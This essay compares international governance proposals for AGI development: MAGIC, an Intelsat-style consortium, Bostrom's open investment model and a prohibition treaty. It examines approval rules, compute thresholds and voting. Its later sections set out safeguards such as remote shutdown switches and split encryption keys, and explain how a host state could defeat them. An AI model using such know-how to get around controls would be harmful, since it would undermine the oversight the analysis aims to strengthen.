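If a treaty for a joint AGI project gave America's allies little real influence, the United States would have about the same control over the project as if it acted alone, and would face much less resistance. If the American government announced that it alone would build AGI and that everybody else had to stop, its allies would object and might restrict the sale of chip-making equipment, and many foreign researchers would refuse to help. If it made the same announcement through a treaty signed by nine democracies, the allies would be legally bound to stop their own companies, their researchers could join the project with a clear conscience, and a country that refused to cooperate would appear to be in the wrong.

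MacAskill's note for Forethought provides some support for this objection, although he is arguing for the project. He tells American readers that it would let the United States "entrench its dominance in AI" by creating a monopoly it largely controls. He expects an international project to attract people from other countries who would be nervous about helping a purely American one. He also says the plan asks fairly little of the United States, which would still decide most things. These are sensible ways to persuade Washington, but a critic would also use them to argue that the other members are there to make American control acceptable.

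None of the main critics explicitly accuses a joint project of legitimising undeserved power. In a 2024 note, Forethought objects that a monopoly's checks and balances would fail. Buterin comes closer, fearing that centralised regulation could lead to permanent totalitarianism even if it made extinction less likely. But he complains that people would not trust the consortium, whereas the objection about legitimacy assumes that they would. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose alternative appears below, objects mainly on practical grounds such as cost and delay. In this debate, only a reader of Bostrom's paper makes the accusation explicitly, and does so against Bostrom's own proposal.

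MacAskill treats legitimacy as a benefit of an international project, which he rates as more legitimate than an American project and less legitimate than one led by the United Nations. Whether he is right about the American comparison depends on how much the other members could refuse. A veto over releasing a model would restrain the project, but a seat on a board that one country can outvote would mostly quiet outside criticism. Under MacAskill's draft treaty, whether the other members have a real veto could depend on how non-voting shares are counted, so the project's legitimacy might depend on a detail that few citizens would hear about.

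### How a consortium could become a government

Buterin also thought that if MAGIC built superintelligence, it would naturally become a minimal world government. He didn't explain how, but two supporters of joint projects, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), do so in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, starting with the question of whom the AI obeys. The project would write rules for its AI, and somebody would have to settle unclear cases and change the rules when necessary. The obvious choice is the project's governing board, which would then have the final say over how the AI behaves and over every later system the project built.

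The next step is an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that soon only the project has superintelligence. MacAskill and Hadshar think it might then be able to automate nearly the whole economy, quickly build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed, and stop anyone else from developing similar systems. Other governments would still exist, but the project would decide how much power they kept.

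This argument depends on the explosion being fast, long and concentrated in one place. If competitors caught up within a few months, or if new factories and laboratory experiments still took years, the project would be very influential but would not govern anybody. MacAskill and Hadshar call their examples speculative but think the possibility is serious enough to affect how governments design a project, which seems reasonable given the stakes.

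They also concede that a consortium could be harder to restrain than a private company or a single country's project. A private company is the least likely kind of developer to become a world government, because its own government has an army and can take it over. A single country's project would be harder to restrain, but other countries might still threaten war or refuse to supply chip-making equipment. A consortium would have more military power than any one member and could include the whole chip supply chain. Adding members would make it more representative, but would also leave fewer countries outside that were strong enough to oppose it.

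Something like world government could also emerge without superintelligence. An organisation that can forbid training runs anywhere needs inspectors in many countries, records of who owns chips, and penalties for governments that refuse to cooperate. As algorithms improve, it has to inspect smaller and smaller machines. Buterin observes that stopping every small group with a few graphics chips would take a world government. MAGIC would not start as one, but repeatedly lowering its compute limit would push it in that direction.

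Buterin's experience with Gitcoin, a scheme for funding public projects through small donations, suggests why such a body might also become less democratic over time. He once persuaded the organisers to let people pay to reduce the money a project received, and many participants hated it. He concluded that groups find it much harder to agree on what to punish than on what to support, and that even quite democratic organisations often leave punishment to a central board. A consortium that controlled permission to train would spend much of its time refusing applications and punishing violations. Its members might well hand this work to a small committee, which would then have most of the consortium's power.

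### Compared with what?

Supporters of a joint project reply that the critics are comparing it with an ideal. If AGI is coming anyway, somebody will control it, and the realistic candidates are one government or a few companies. MacAskill compares an international project with three alternatives:

| Alternative | What an international project would do better | What it would do worse |
|---|---|---|
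| A project run by the US government alone | Restrain each country, which lowers the risk of an AI-enabled dictatorship; be more legitimate; share benefits formally; perhaps have a longer lead | Be more bureaucratic, and so perhaps less competent or slower than its rivals; possibly be harder to keep secure |
| Private companies with regulation | Be more likely to have a monopoly, and so more time to deal with risks; perhaps have better security | Concentrate power, which someone could abuse; innovate less |
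| A project led by the United Nations | Be easier to achieve; concede less to authoritarian countries; avoid deadlock in the Security Council | Be less legitimate; be less likely to include China, which could lead to a race or a conflict |

The reply is strongest when the alternative is the American project, which would have the same monopoly without foreign governments on its board, but it is much weaker when the alternative is regulated companies. MacAskill lists the abuse of power as a drawback of a joint project in that second comparison, and names it among his main hesitations, along with bureaucracy and how unusual the arrangement would be. He mostly answers Forethought's earlier worry by arguing that the extra time to manage dangerous AI is worth the risk.

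MacAskill and Hadshar also argue against private development. A company's AGI would by default serve its chief executive or shareholders, and corporate governance rules are not meant for political power. A chief executive could outwit the board or, once the AGI was strong enough, ignore it. They also expect governments to take over any company that got close to AGI, which would produce a government project anyway, set up hastily and without allies. This prediction undermines the earlier point that companies are easy to restrain, because a government that stepped in to stop a company from becoming too powerful would then have the AGI itself.

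They expect a coalition to build in checks because each member would fear the others. Few leaders of democracies want to be dictators, so the typical coalition member probably would not want to be one either. In a footnote's example, any given leader has a 20% chance of trying to turn the project into a dictatorship. If four leaders had to agree, and their inclinations were independent, the chance that all four would try would be 0.2^4, or 0.16%.

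The footnote's figure is low mainly because it assumes that the leaders' decisions are independent. But leaders respond to the same wars, economic crises and political movements, and a powerful ally can put pressure on the others. If there were a 5% chance of some event that made all four willing to go along, the overall risk would be at least 5%, about thirty times the footnote's figure.

The odds also depend on how many leaders really have to agree. Under the fuller version of MacAskill's voting rule, a major decision would need six of the nine founders, and the same arithmetic gives odds of about 1 in 16,000. But the United States could make ordinary decisions alone, so for those the odds would be the original 20%. A leader who wanted absolute power might not hold a vote at all. The members would then have to rely on whatever technical restraints they had placed on the data centres and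 the weights.

MacAskill and Hadshar prefer a coalition of democracies to a project in which every country votes, mainly because the United States would not agree to the latter. They also think including every country would gain little, because going from one ruler to a hundred million represented citizens multiplies the number of people with a say by a hundred million, while going from a few hundred million to eight billion multiplies it by only ten or so. This way of counting is convenient for the founders. People in India or Nigeria would go from having no vote to having one, and that gain is no smaller for them because the founders' citizens already vote.

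To protect outsiders, the note recommends giving them large benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty. It also recommends a temporary arrangement, like Intelsat's, so that countries could negotiate the permanent one with help from advanced AI. Each member's voting power would stay fixed in the meantime so that no country could gain control of the project by using AI to increase its population very quickly, perhaps by creating digital citizens.

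A reader of the note, Ebenezer Dukakis, objected that fixed votes for each country would not solve this, because a faction within a country could multiply its own supporters, win national elections and take over that country's vote in the project. People might also begin to choose their national governments mainly to gain influence over the project, so that separate democracies would behave like one large one and could all fail together. He would prefer institutions that could survive several failures at once.

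Another reader argued that officials would be as likely as company executives to make the AI serve their own interests, since democracies have never faced such a large and sudden opportunity to seize power. This reader wanted to train AI on small computers owned by many people. That would protect strongly against a monopoly, but it isn't practical yet because leading models currently need thousands of chips with fast connections between them.

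### Shareholders instead of member states

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) offers an alternative for those who worry that a consortium would be a powerful new institution with untested rules. It proposes leaving AGI development to one or more companies and encouraging people and governments worldwide to buy their shares. The host government, most likely the United States, would regulate the companies. It would also promise not to nationalise them, impose special punitive taxes or force foreign shareholders to sell. Bostrom regards the current situation as an imperfect version of this model. He doesn't claim to be highly confident in the model, and put it forward so that people could compare it with the more radical plans.

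His objections to those plans are mostly practical. Treaties take a long time to negotiate, governments would have to raise enormous sums, and a laboratory with staff from many countries would be hard to protect from spies. He also points out that a CERN or an Intelsat for AGI would not stop anybody else from building AGI unless states separately agreed to ban it. He grants that a collaboration between governments might seem more legitimate than a company. It could also be a better deal for other countries, because the United States would probably tax the profits of an American company.

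No international body would control compute under this model. Each company would choose what to train on its machines and which products to sell, but the host government could block a training run or a release, or stop the development of stronger models until the company met its safety standards.

Other governments could buy shares and vote with them, ban products in their own countries, put diplomatic pressure on Washington or, as a last resort, seize data centres on their territory. Bostrom suggests that no single country should own more than a fixed proportion of the shares, such as 20%. States could still add an international agreement on AI safety later.

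However, widespread ownership would not guarantee widespread control. In Bostrom's example of a single company, "AGI Corp", ordinary shares have one vote each, a middle class has ten, and a top class, which might go to the founders and other key parties, has a thousand. He says that these numbers are only illustrations and that votes should ideally be spread widely too. But if 1% of the shares were in the top class and the rest were ordinary, the owners of that 1% would have 91% of the votes. Even if the top class made up only about 0.1% of the shares, its owners would have a majority, so a few people in California could control a company with shareholders in every country.

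AGI Corp would also bring back the problem of having no rival. The host government could help it stay ahead by denying competitors advanced chips, subsidizing the company and not enforcing competition law when it buys other developers. A version with several companies would avoid this, but none of them could safely slow down while the others were close behind. Bostrom doesn't favor either version.

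He argues that open investment would be fairer than an American government project, using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). If the United States owned AGI and shared it equally among its citizens, the global coefficient would be about 0.96, because 95.8% of people would get nothing. He estimates the coefficient for worldwide share ownership at about 0.90 to 0.92, so open investment would be slightly less unequal.

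An international consortium would do better than either on this measure. Under MacAskill's proposal, the United States would get 52% of the shares. The other eight founders, who have about 5% of the world's population, would get 15%, and 10% would be reserved for countries in good standing. If every citizen gets an equal part of their country's share, as Bostrom assumes for the United States, and the reserved shares go to everyone outside the nine founders, the coefficient depends on who buys the remaining 23%. It would be about 0.6 if governments from the rest of the world bought it, and about 0.85 if a few rich investors did. Bostrom's fairness argument is therefore a good one against nationalisation but not against a consortium, although he could still say that a consortium is much less likely to happen.

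### Whether property is safer than a treaty

Bostrom thinks American law would protect shareholders better than a treaty would protect member states. In 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that their countries would continue to cooperate fully on atomic energy after the war unless both decided to stop. Congress ended this cooperation in 1946, and Britain had to develop the technology again at great expense. Even a ratified treaty gives other countries no remedy in American courts if Congress later passes a conflicting law. But the Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property, and foreign owners can sue for it.

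The constitutional requirement to compensate investors fairly protects their money much better than their influence. If the American government nationalised AGI Corp and paid every shareholder a fair price, it could satisfy the Constitution and still gain sole control of AGI. A pension fund would probably be content with that, but a foreign government that had bought shares to have a say in how AGI developed would lose that say. Bostrom hopes that rich and influential shareholders in America and abroad would oppose nationalisation, but many might be happy to sell at a high enough price.

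A reader of the paper thought it just gave a new name to letting companies do as they liked, and did nothing to prevent one of them from using AGI to take over the world. The reply was that the company and the host government could each stop a dangerous system, and the government could watch for companies trying to seize power. A project that the government runs itself has only one such veto.

Giving both the company and the government a veto helps prevent a reckless release, provided that the government knows about the system beforehand. It offers no protection if the two cooperate, and one of Bostrom's suggestions would make that more likely. Because he expects AI to develop too quickly for ordinary regulation, he suggests placing officials inside the company or arranging regular meetings with a government task force, perhaps including the President. The better this worked, the less independent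 the two vetoes would be. A consortium would at least include governments that did not answer to the same President.

The accusation about legitimacy came from another reader, who had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion. By the time of the discussion, the company was planning to raise money at a valuation of $170 billion. The reader thought that founders and early investors had made the world more dangerous, and that Bostrom's model would legitimise their enormous profits and extra influence over the future. Someone replied that society shouldn't confiscate money from people who invested under the existing rules, but could tax them more, for example by adding ten percentage points to the tax rate on gains above a trillion dollars. This is a fair answer to the objection about profits, but it doesn't address influence, because paying more tax on dividends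 doesn't reduce a founder's votes.

### A ban without a builder

States could also restrict advanced AI without building it together. Buterin wonders whether people would prefer a ban on extremely advanced AI research, perhaps with an exception for biomedical work. He would also require developers to publish any model that remains legal. Developers would then have less to gain from working right up to the legal limit, and everybody would have access to the same models.

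He only asks whether this would be more popular than licensing a few developers, and he doesn't specify a compute threshold or say who would enforce the ban. Miotti's recent articles don't specify a threshold either, though his 2023 draft treaty did.

Under a ban of this kind, companies and universities would keep their own machines and decide how to use them within the limit. The agreement would replace permission to train with a general prohibition. Buterin's version would also make publication compulsory, so developers would not decide whether to release a model. The choice of limit would then be especially important, because nobody could recall a legal model that turned out to be dangerous, and lowering the limit would only affect later models.

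A successful ban would remove the most dramatic objection to MAGIC, since no organisation would have a superintelligence it could use to govern the world. Some concentration of power would remain, because somebody would have to decide what counted as biomedical research. Nearly any general-purpose model could help with medicine, so an agency that approved the exceptions could in practice choose who was allowed to build advanced AI. The members could limit this power by publishing the criteria and every decision. They could also allow no exceptions, but that would give up some of the most valuable uses of AI.

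The members could also reduce the agency's discretion by writing a schedule for lowering the compute limit into the treaty. At the pace of algorithmic progress that Ho and colleagues cite, halving the limit about every seven months would keep it roughly as strict as at the start. The members would need to vote only to depart from the schedule. This would avoid the deadlock that could weaken MAGIC's limit, but a fixed schedule would be too loose if progress sped up and too strict if it slowed. The limit would also eventually cover small machines, and enforcing it would then require the intrusive inspections that make people worry about a world government.

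Buterin doesn't expect a ban to last forever, because he thinks some small group would eventually build superintelligence. He also thinks even a ten-year delay in technology would be extremely harmful, and he supports restrictions reluctantly. He would use the delay to develop technology that helps people defend themselves, such as faster vaccines and more secure computers, and AI tools that leave humans in charge. His follow-up essay, *d/acc* (2025), describes the aim as avoiding both catastrophe and a permanent loss of human power.

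Forethought's 2024 note mentions a milder arrangement, in which several companies would go on developing AI but would need a central body's approval to train significantly more capable models. The body would control only this approval, so it would have no models of its own to favour, and the companies would still have the expertise and motive to expose each other. They would also have a strong motive to influence the body, because a company approved six months before its competitors would have the frontier to itself for that time. The body could reduce this risk by approving a level of capability instead of a particular company, so that anyone who met the same safety conditions could train up to it.

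## Who decides which projects run under each proposal

One way to compare the proposals is to send the same applications to all of them. Imagine these applicants:

- A university in a country that has not joined wants to use 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train a biology model. That would keep 1,000 H100 chips busy for about five months.
- A company in a member country wants to use 2 × 10^27 FLOP to train a general-purpose model. The largest data centre of May 2026 would need about 76 days for it.
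- A team inside the consortium has invented a new kind of model that works well at small scale, and wants to make it much larger.

The applications go to MAGIC, the Centre for Future Generations' European laboratory, MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI, Bostrom's Open Global Investment, and a prohibition treaty.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, the same figure as MAGIC's, and require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would oversee a technical body headed by a Director-General.

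### The university in a non-member country

The university wants to use five times as much compute as MAGIC's suggested limit allows, so cloud providers in member countries would have to refuse the training run. But the university's own government never agreed to the limit. If the country already had 1,000 suitable chips, the university could train the model there, and the members' main response would be to restrict future chip sales to that country.

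Hausenloy and colleagues also write that narrow systems, such as those for medical imaging, would be unaffected. A biology model seems to qualify, but the compute limit applies to every model regardless of its purpose, and they describe no procedure for exemptions. They probably assumed that narrow models would stay below 10^24 FLOP. MAGIC might eventually build a biology model itself, since it would start with narrow scientific systems, but it would share the results with its members, and the university's country is not a member.

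Under the prohibition treaty, the technical body could exempt medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other activities, even above the limit, if the Director-General considered them safe and neither the United States nor China vetoed the exemption. It is unclear whether a university outside the treaty could apply. One article reserves supervised AI work for members, but according to the commentary, outsiders could still rent chips in member countries over the internet.

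Under the treaty, members would presume that any unauthorised development above the limits was aimed at superintelligence. If the university were refused permission and went ahead with its biology model anyway, members could treat the project as an attempt to build a system capable of destroying humanity. They would begin with diplomacy and sanctions but might eventually disrupt the project.

Under MacAskill's design, the university would not need permission, because its model is far below the limit of 10^27 FLOP. But it would have trouble getting the chips, because only members could buy H100s or anything better. Forethought's draft does not mention renting, so a cloud provider in a member country could perhaps run the job if the university's government was in good standing. The university could also buy Nvidia's previous model, the A100. It is about a third as fast as the H100, so roughly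 3,200 of them would finish in the same five months. The chip rule would therefore make the project more expensive but might not stop it.

The European laboratory would not restrict outsiders and might help them. Petropoulos and colleagues would let universities from non-member countries join specific programmes under strict security rules. In a lower-tier programme, the Programme Director would choose the partners and award the grants. Compute would hardly be an obstacle for the biology model, which would use only about three and a half hours of the laboratory's full capacity. Security might be an obstacle, because the leadership could put a biology programme in the upper tier if it might help someone make a weapon. The laboratory would also rent out spare chips, but Petropoulos and colleagues mention only private customers.

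Under Open Global Investment, a university outside the host country would seek compute from a cloud company, which would decide mainly on whether the university could pay. The host government could forbid the sale. Bostrom expects companies to work within a framework for responsible AI development that this government defines, so the university would depend on rules it had no vote on.

### The company in a member country

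The company's application would get little consideration under either MAGIC or the prohibition treaty. The run is 2,000 times the limit in both, and a general-purpose model does not fit the treaty's exemptions well.

Moving abroad would be much harder for the company than for the university. The company would need hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, and few countries outside MAGIC could assemble that many under export controls. China would be an exception if it did not join, since Epoch AI's median estimate implies that it had the equivalent of about two million H100s at the end of 2025. The treaty would also require the company to give the technical body 14 days' notice and get its approval before shipping its chips abroad.

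The company could keep selling its existing models under the treaty. It could also train them further, up to a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP, but would need approval above 10^22 FLOP. The MAGIC proposal has no separate rule for this.

MacAskill's consortium would consider the application. The United States could decide with its 52% of the votes unless the members added such approvals to the list of major decisions. The consortium would also have to verify that the model would not gain the ability to "meaningfully automate AI R&D". This is a more definite test than most of the proposals offer, but a general-purpose model would have trouble passing it because much of AI research consists of writing and testing software. Scher and colleagues note that some large technology companies already claim that AI writes a substantial part of their code. The company could propose a model with weak programming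 skills instead, but it would attract few customers.

The company might instead try to avoid the approval rule. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, notes a disagreement about whether a threshold should count only the compute used for a model's initial training or also the compute developers later use to improve and run it. MacAskill's draft does not specify which. If only initial training counted, the company could use 9 × 10^26 FLOP for initial training and the remaining 1.1 × 10^27 for later improvements without needing to apply for approval.

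If the consortium refused, the company could compete for the contract to develop AGI, which members would award by a two-thirds vote. The company would gain little by moving to a non-member country. Non-member countries would lose their good standing if they trained a model above the same limit without permission, and they could not buy the necessary chips.

The company would not need the European laboratory's permission, though it would still have to obey European and national law. If it asked to rent the laboratory's spare chips, the leadership would decide. But the run would take up the whole laboratory for about 58 days, and no laboratory with its own programmes would have that much capacity to spare.

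Under Bostrom's Open Global Investment model, the company would approve its own run, and the host government could block it on safety grounds. The model also allows for further international agreements, which could give other countries a say if the host government accepted them.

### The team with a new kind of model

MAGIC should be the most receptive to this team, at least if the new model is easier to understand or control than existing ones. Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC to develop safer designs and move away from scaling up today's models. The team would still have to show that its system was safe before enlarging it, but Hausenloy and colleagues do not specify who would judge the evidence.

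If MAGIC refused, the team could not pursue the project elsewhere, because other laboratories could not legally train the model and non-compete clauses would prevent the researchers from working on similar projects after they left. The alternative version of MAGIC, a network of fewer than ten laboratories, would be better for the team because another laboratory might take up the idea.

The prohibition treaty would do almost the opposite. It has no consortium, so the closest equivalent is a team at a laboratory in a member country. Any run above 10^22 FLOP could use only techniques on the technical body's whitelist, and a new kind of model would presumably need techniques that were not on it. The treaty would also restrict research into more capable general AI, and inspectors would treat an unfamiliar method as evidence of such research, so applying to use one could get the team into trouble.

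Scher and colleagues justify this strictness by citing an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that pace, a 10^22 run could match today's 10^24 run in a little over four years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, was alone worth about two years of ordinary progress, according to an estimate from the same source. A similar discovery could make the limits much too high before the members can react.

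But the same rule would hold back safer designs. Scher and colleagues want the ban to last until researchers have a long record of solving AI control problems, and some of those solutions may be new kinds of model. The technical body could add a technique to the whitelist or exempt a project, unless the United States or China vetoed the decision. How much the rule held back safer designs would depend largely on how often the body did this. One of the suggested conditions for lifting the ban is a globally monitored AI development project, so the treaty might eventually lead to something like MAGIC.

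At the European laboratory, the team would probably apply to start a programme and spend three months improving its plan with a panel of experts. The leadership would then decide whether to approve it. If the model needed different chips, the team could get help from "Systems Engineers", technical staff who would track work across the laboratory and connect teams that needed each other, for example when nobody wanted to write algorithms for chips that did not exist yet.

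The politicians on the Member Representative Board would separately have to approve any significant increase in the model's size, but Petropoulos and colleagues do not specify what counts as significant. A team that was turned down could try to continue at a company or university, because the laboratory would have no power over outside work.

MacAskill's draft has no rule for deciding on the team's request. The members would adopt a responsible scaling policy by a two-thirds vote, but the contractor and whoever divided the chips would presumably decide on individual runs. Outside the consortium, the researchers could develop their idea freely up to 10^27 FLOP, which is more than any training run Epoch AI lists.

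MacAskill's main proposal includes two further controls that he leaves out of the draft treaty. The leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. The consortium would also encrypt its models' weights, if technically feasible, and could unlock them only with the consent of two-thirds of the founders.

The encryption would not prevent the team from training a new model from scratch, because there would be no old weights to unlock. The switches could stop any run, but MacAskill does not explain whether one leader could use them alone. If so, New Zealand could halt a project that the United States supported with its majority of the votes.

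Under Open Global Investment, the team's managers would decide. Bostrom wants stronger corporate governance, so the board might review a large or risky run, and the host government could still block it. The researchers could also leave and raise money for their own company, as some OpenAI employees did when they founded Anthropic.

### The decisions side by side

The table shows how each proposal would handle the three applications and who would make the related decisions.

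| Proposal | Permission to train | Allocation of compute | Release decisions | Threshold and who may change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | University: no renting in member countries. Company: banned. Team: after proof of safety, judge not specified | Not specified | After safety checks, decision-maker not specified | 10^24 FLOP. MAGIC would lower it over time, voting rule not specified |
| European laboratory | University and company: none needed from the laboratory. Team: leadership, plus the Member Representative Board for significant scaling | Leadership, with at least a quarter reserved for fundamental research | Member Representative Board for significant releases | None for outsiders. The Member Representative Board would approve internal safety thresholds |
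| Intelsat for AGI | University: none needed, but no right to buy H100s. Company: the consortium, apparently by simple majority. Team: not specified for single runs | Not specified | Two-thirds of votes, plus two-thirds of founders in the main proposal | 10^27 FLOP. The consortium could change it, apparently by simple majority |
| Open Global Investment | All three: the developer, unless the host government objects | Each company | Each company, unless the host government objects | Up to the host government |
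| Prohibition treaty | University: banned unless exempt. Company: banned. Team: approved techniques only, with American and Chinese consent above 10^22 FLOP | Owners of the chips, within the treaty's limits | Apparently the developer, though the technical body could ask for a copy of the model | 10^24 FLOP. The Director-General could change it for 30 days, then the Executive Council would have to agree |

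The treaty has the clearest procedure for changing a threshold. If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General could lower the threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China accepted it. This would help in an emergency, but either country could restore the old threshold by withholding its acceptance, so the procedure would not prevent the long deadlock that threatens MAGIC's limit.

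The thresholds also differ by a factor of a thousand. *International Agreements on AI Safety* finds that proposals for international agreements generally favour lower limits than existing legislation. MacAskill's threshold of 10^27 FLOP is unusually high, partly because he wants to stop others from automating AI research rather than to stop most advanced AI.

### When an applicant has nowhere else to go

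If the European laboratory refused a project, the university could look for another sponsor, or the team could take its idea to a company. Under MAGIC or the prohibition treaty, a refusal could end the project in every member country. Applicants under these two proposals have the greatest need for clear criteria, a deadline and a way to appeal.

The MAGIC proposal has the strictest monopoly but gives the least detail about how projects would be approved. The proposal for a European laboratory, which includes no monopoly, describes panels, trial periods and several boards. This is partly because the MAGIC proposal is only a few pages long, while Petropoulos and colleagues wrote a full blueprint for an institution they hoped the EU would soon create. A strict monopoly could also have good approval rules.

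The ban proposed by Scher and colleagues includes a fairly detailed approval process. Before a run above 10^22 FLOP, the developer would have to hand over the training code, give supervised access to the data and estimate the total compute. An American and a Chinese inspector, both at the data centre, would each have to approve the run in writing. The technical body could later pause it if the model showed worrying abilities.

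However, the article on training sets no deadline and does not require the inspectors to give reasons. Either inspector could reject a German company's model because it competed with one from their own country. The treaty has a procedure for disputes between members, so the company would presumably have to persuade the German government to take up its case.

A slow decision can harm a project nearly as much as a refusal. The compute used for leading models more than doubles in six months at the pace Epoch AI reports. If MacAskill's consortium approved one company in January and its competitor in July, the competitor's planned model could be out of date before training began. Intelsat's members had six months to answer requests for separate satellite systems, a period that would be too long for AI.

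### More votes than criteria

Most of the proposals give some account of who would vote, but the criteria for those votes are much harder to find. Two conscientious boards following MacAskill's draft could agree on how many votes a release needed and reach opposite conclusions about whether the model was safe enough.

The European laboratory has useful criteria for choosing a programme, such as whether it would be important and whether anyone else would do it, but they are little help in deciding whether to make a model ten times larger. That decision would require a Safety and Security Framework, which the laboratory's leadership and an expert board would still have to write. MacAskill similarly leaves the details to a future scaling policy. The prohibition treaty relies on a list of approved techniques, but its exemptions depend on what the Director-General considers safe.

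Deciding which projects to run is partly a scientific problem. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models by what they can do, but they propose limiting compute instead because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Sastry and colleagues similarly call compute allocation a blunt tool because it works only if officials can tell beforehand which projects will be useful and which will be harmful. A consortium that puts projects to a vote would still have to decide without this information.

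A clear purpose would help a consortium choose between projects. Sastry and colleagues point out that a joint project could provide compute for AI research of any kind, train frontier models, work on public goods such as medicine and clean energy, or study AI safety. The same proposal for the university's biology model would be an excellent candidate at a laboratory devoted to public goods and a poor one at a laboratory devoted to safety.

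Governments could also control the total supply of chips instead of judging individual projects. One of Sastry and colleagues' ideas is a "compute reserve", in which one or more governments would buy most of the leading chips and release them at a pace that gave society time to adapt. For example, the reserve might review the evidence every six months and, if progress seemed too fast, fill only half of each order.

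If a university ordered 1,000 chips for a biology project, it would get 500, and the project would take ten months instead of five. A company building a new chatbot would also wait twice as long, so nobody would have to decide which project mattered more. This treats buyers equally, but it would slow harmless projects as much as dangerous ones. The reserve could also refuse to supply buyers it had not vetted, but it would then need criteria for approving them.

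Sastry and colleagues wrote in early 2024 that there was no widespread agreement on how to govern a CERN for AI, and that it was far from clear whether the existing proposals had a satisfactory answer. The three more detailed designs that appeared later have made progress on boards, votes and inspections, but that judgement still holds for the hardest decision, which is when to build more capable AI.

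### Requiring several signatures

If nobody can be sure that a run is safe, one option is to require several parties to agree before it starts. In Sastry and colleagues' version, the chips would enforce this. The developer would submit the job, each party would review and digitally sign it, and the chips would start only if they detected all the signatures. The signatories could be government regulators, independent auditors or an international body.

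Nuclear weapons have a comparable safeguard, which requires more than one authorised person to unlock them. Sastry and colleagues stress that the idea is speculative for AI chips. Engineers would have to modify hardware and software, and a flaw could let somebody forge a signature or shut down a data centre. The treaty's two inspectors would provide the same safeguard without special chips.

The number of signatures matters a great deal. Suppose that each reviewer wrongly rejects a safe project 10% of the time and approves a dangerous one 50% of the time, and that the reviewers make their decisions independently. The results would be:

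| Rule | Safe projects approved | Dangerous projects approved |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 90% | 50% |
| Both of two reviewers | 81% | 25% |
| Six of nine reviewers | 99% | 25% |
| All nine reviewers | 39% | 0.2% |

On these assumptions, a rule of six out of nine, like the one in MacAskill's main proposal, would stop as many dangerous projects as the treaty's two inspectors would, while approving nearly all the safe ones. Requiring all nine to agree would stop almost all dangerous projects, but also most useful ones. Sastry and colleagues worry that giving many people a veto can block progress even towards the goals the veto was meant to protect.

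The real advantage of six out of nine would be smaller, because the reviewers would not be fully independent. They would all see the same test results and could miss the same danger, and some governments might follow a powerful ally. The inspectors from the United States and China would have little reason to copy each other, but they might reject safe projects out of rivalry much more often than 10% of the time.

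Sastry and colleagues also describe a softer form of shared consent for a joint project. If any member had serious safety or security concerns about the next phase, the project could pause to address them. This would suit the team's request well, since one government could force a closer look at the new model without cancelling it. The members would need to limit the length of a pause, or it would become a veto.

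Reviewers also need enough information to decide, and applicants may be reluctant to provide it. The university's data might include patients' genetic records, and the company would be showing foreign officials its most valuable methods. Under the treaty, inspectors could not remove data or storage devices from the site, but they could remember what they had read.

Sastry and colleagues suggest research into zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A developer might be able to prove that a run would stay below 10^24 FLOP without showing anyone its code. Proving that the resulting model would be safe is much harder, because the developer would first have to know whether it would be safe.

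## Would states join, and could they restrain the strongest member?

A rule that six of nine founders must approve a decision works only if the country with the computers obeys it. Under MacAskill's plan for an Intelsat for AGI, the United States would host half the computing power, and American companies would probably do most of the engineering. If an American government decided to keep the finished AGI for itself, the other founders would need a way to stop it, or at least to avoid being left with nothing.

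In his note for Forethought, MacAskill suggests data centres in several countries, shutdown switches and encrypted model weights. Whether these safeguards would work depends mostly on the engineering, which he says little about.

### How the safeguards would work

MacAskill would put half of the machines in America, partly to make the plan attractive to the US government and partly because electricity there is generally cheaper and its supply easier to expand. If the eight other founders divided their half equally, each would host about 6% of the total. To match the American half, they would have to spread one training run across several countries, which is difficult because the chips exchange data constantly.

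If the shutdown switches held by the founders' leaders worked by sending a stop command, the host could defeat them by cutting the cable. A better design would shut the chips down unless they received new permission, digitally signed by the founders, every few days, so that cutting the cable would turn the data centre off within days.

Unlocking the encrypted weights would take the consent of six of the nine founders, each of which would hold a part. If each country simply held a ninth of the file, all nine would have to cooperate to put it back together. The usual solution is to encrypt the whole file and split the key, with a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. The consortium would choose a random curve

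f(x) = k + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵,

where k is the key. The first founder would receive f(1), the second f(2), and so on up to f(9). Six points are enough to fix a curve of this kind, just as two points fix a straight line, so any six founders could work out k. Five founders would learn nothing about it. (In practice the calculation uses whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, but the principle is the same.)

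This arrangement would give the United States one share of the key, the same as New Zealand. Six of the other eight founders could therefore unlock a model without American consent if they had a copy of the encrypted file, which they would if the model ran in their data centres. The voting rules, however, would give the United States a veto over releasing weights, so it would probably ask for a key that never works without its own share. Engineers could easily do this by encrypting the file a second time with a key that only the United States held.

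### Three ways for a host to defect

A host that wanted to break the agreement could seize the buildings, copy the weights while the model was running, or train a replacement.

| Safeguard | Seizing the buildings | Copying a running model | Training a replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the machines abroad | The other founders keep half | No help, since one site is enough | Takes about twice as long on the host's half |
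| Shutdown switches | Help if the chips need regular permission | Help only if someone acts before the copy is complete | No effect on chips outside the project |
| Split key | Protects weights in storage | No help, since the weights are already unlocked | No help |

Copying a running model looks like the easiest of these. Known methods for computing directly on encrypted data are far too slow for a large model, so the operators have to decrypt the weights inside the machines. A model in commercial service would stay decrypted continuously. If it had a trillion weights of two bytes each, copying all two terabytes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 27 minutes. The other founders would have to notice, confer and use their switches within that time.

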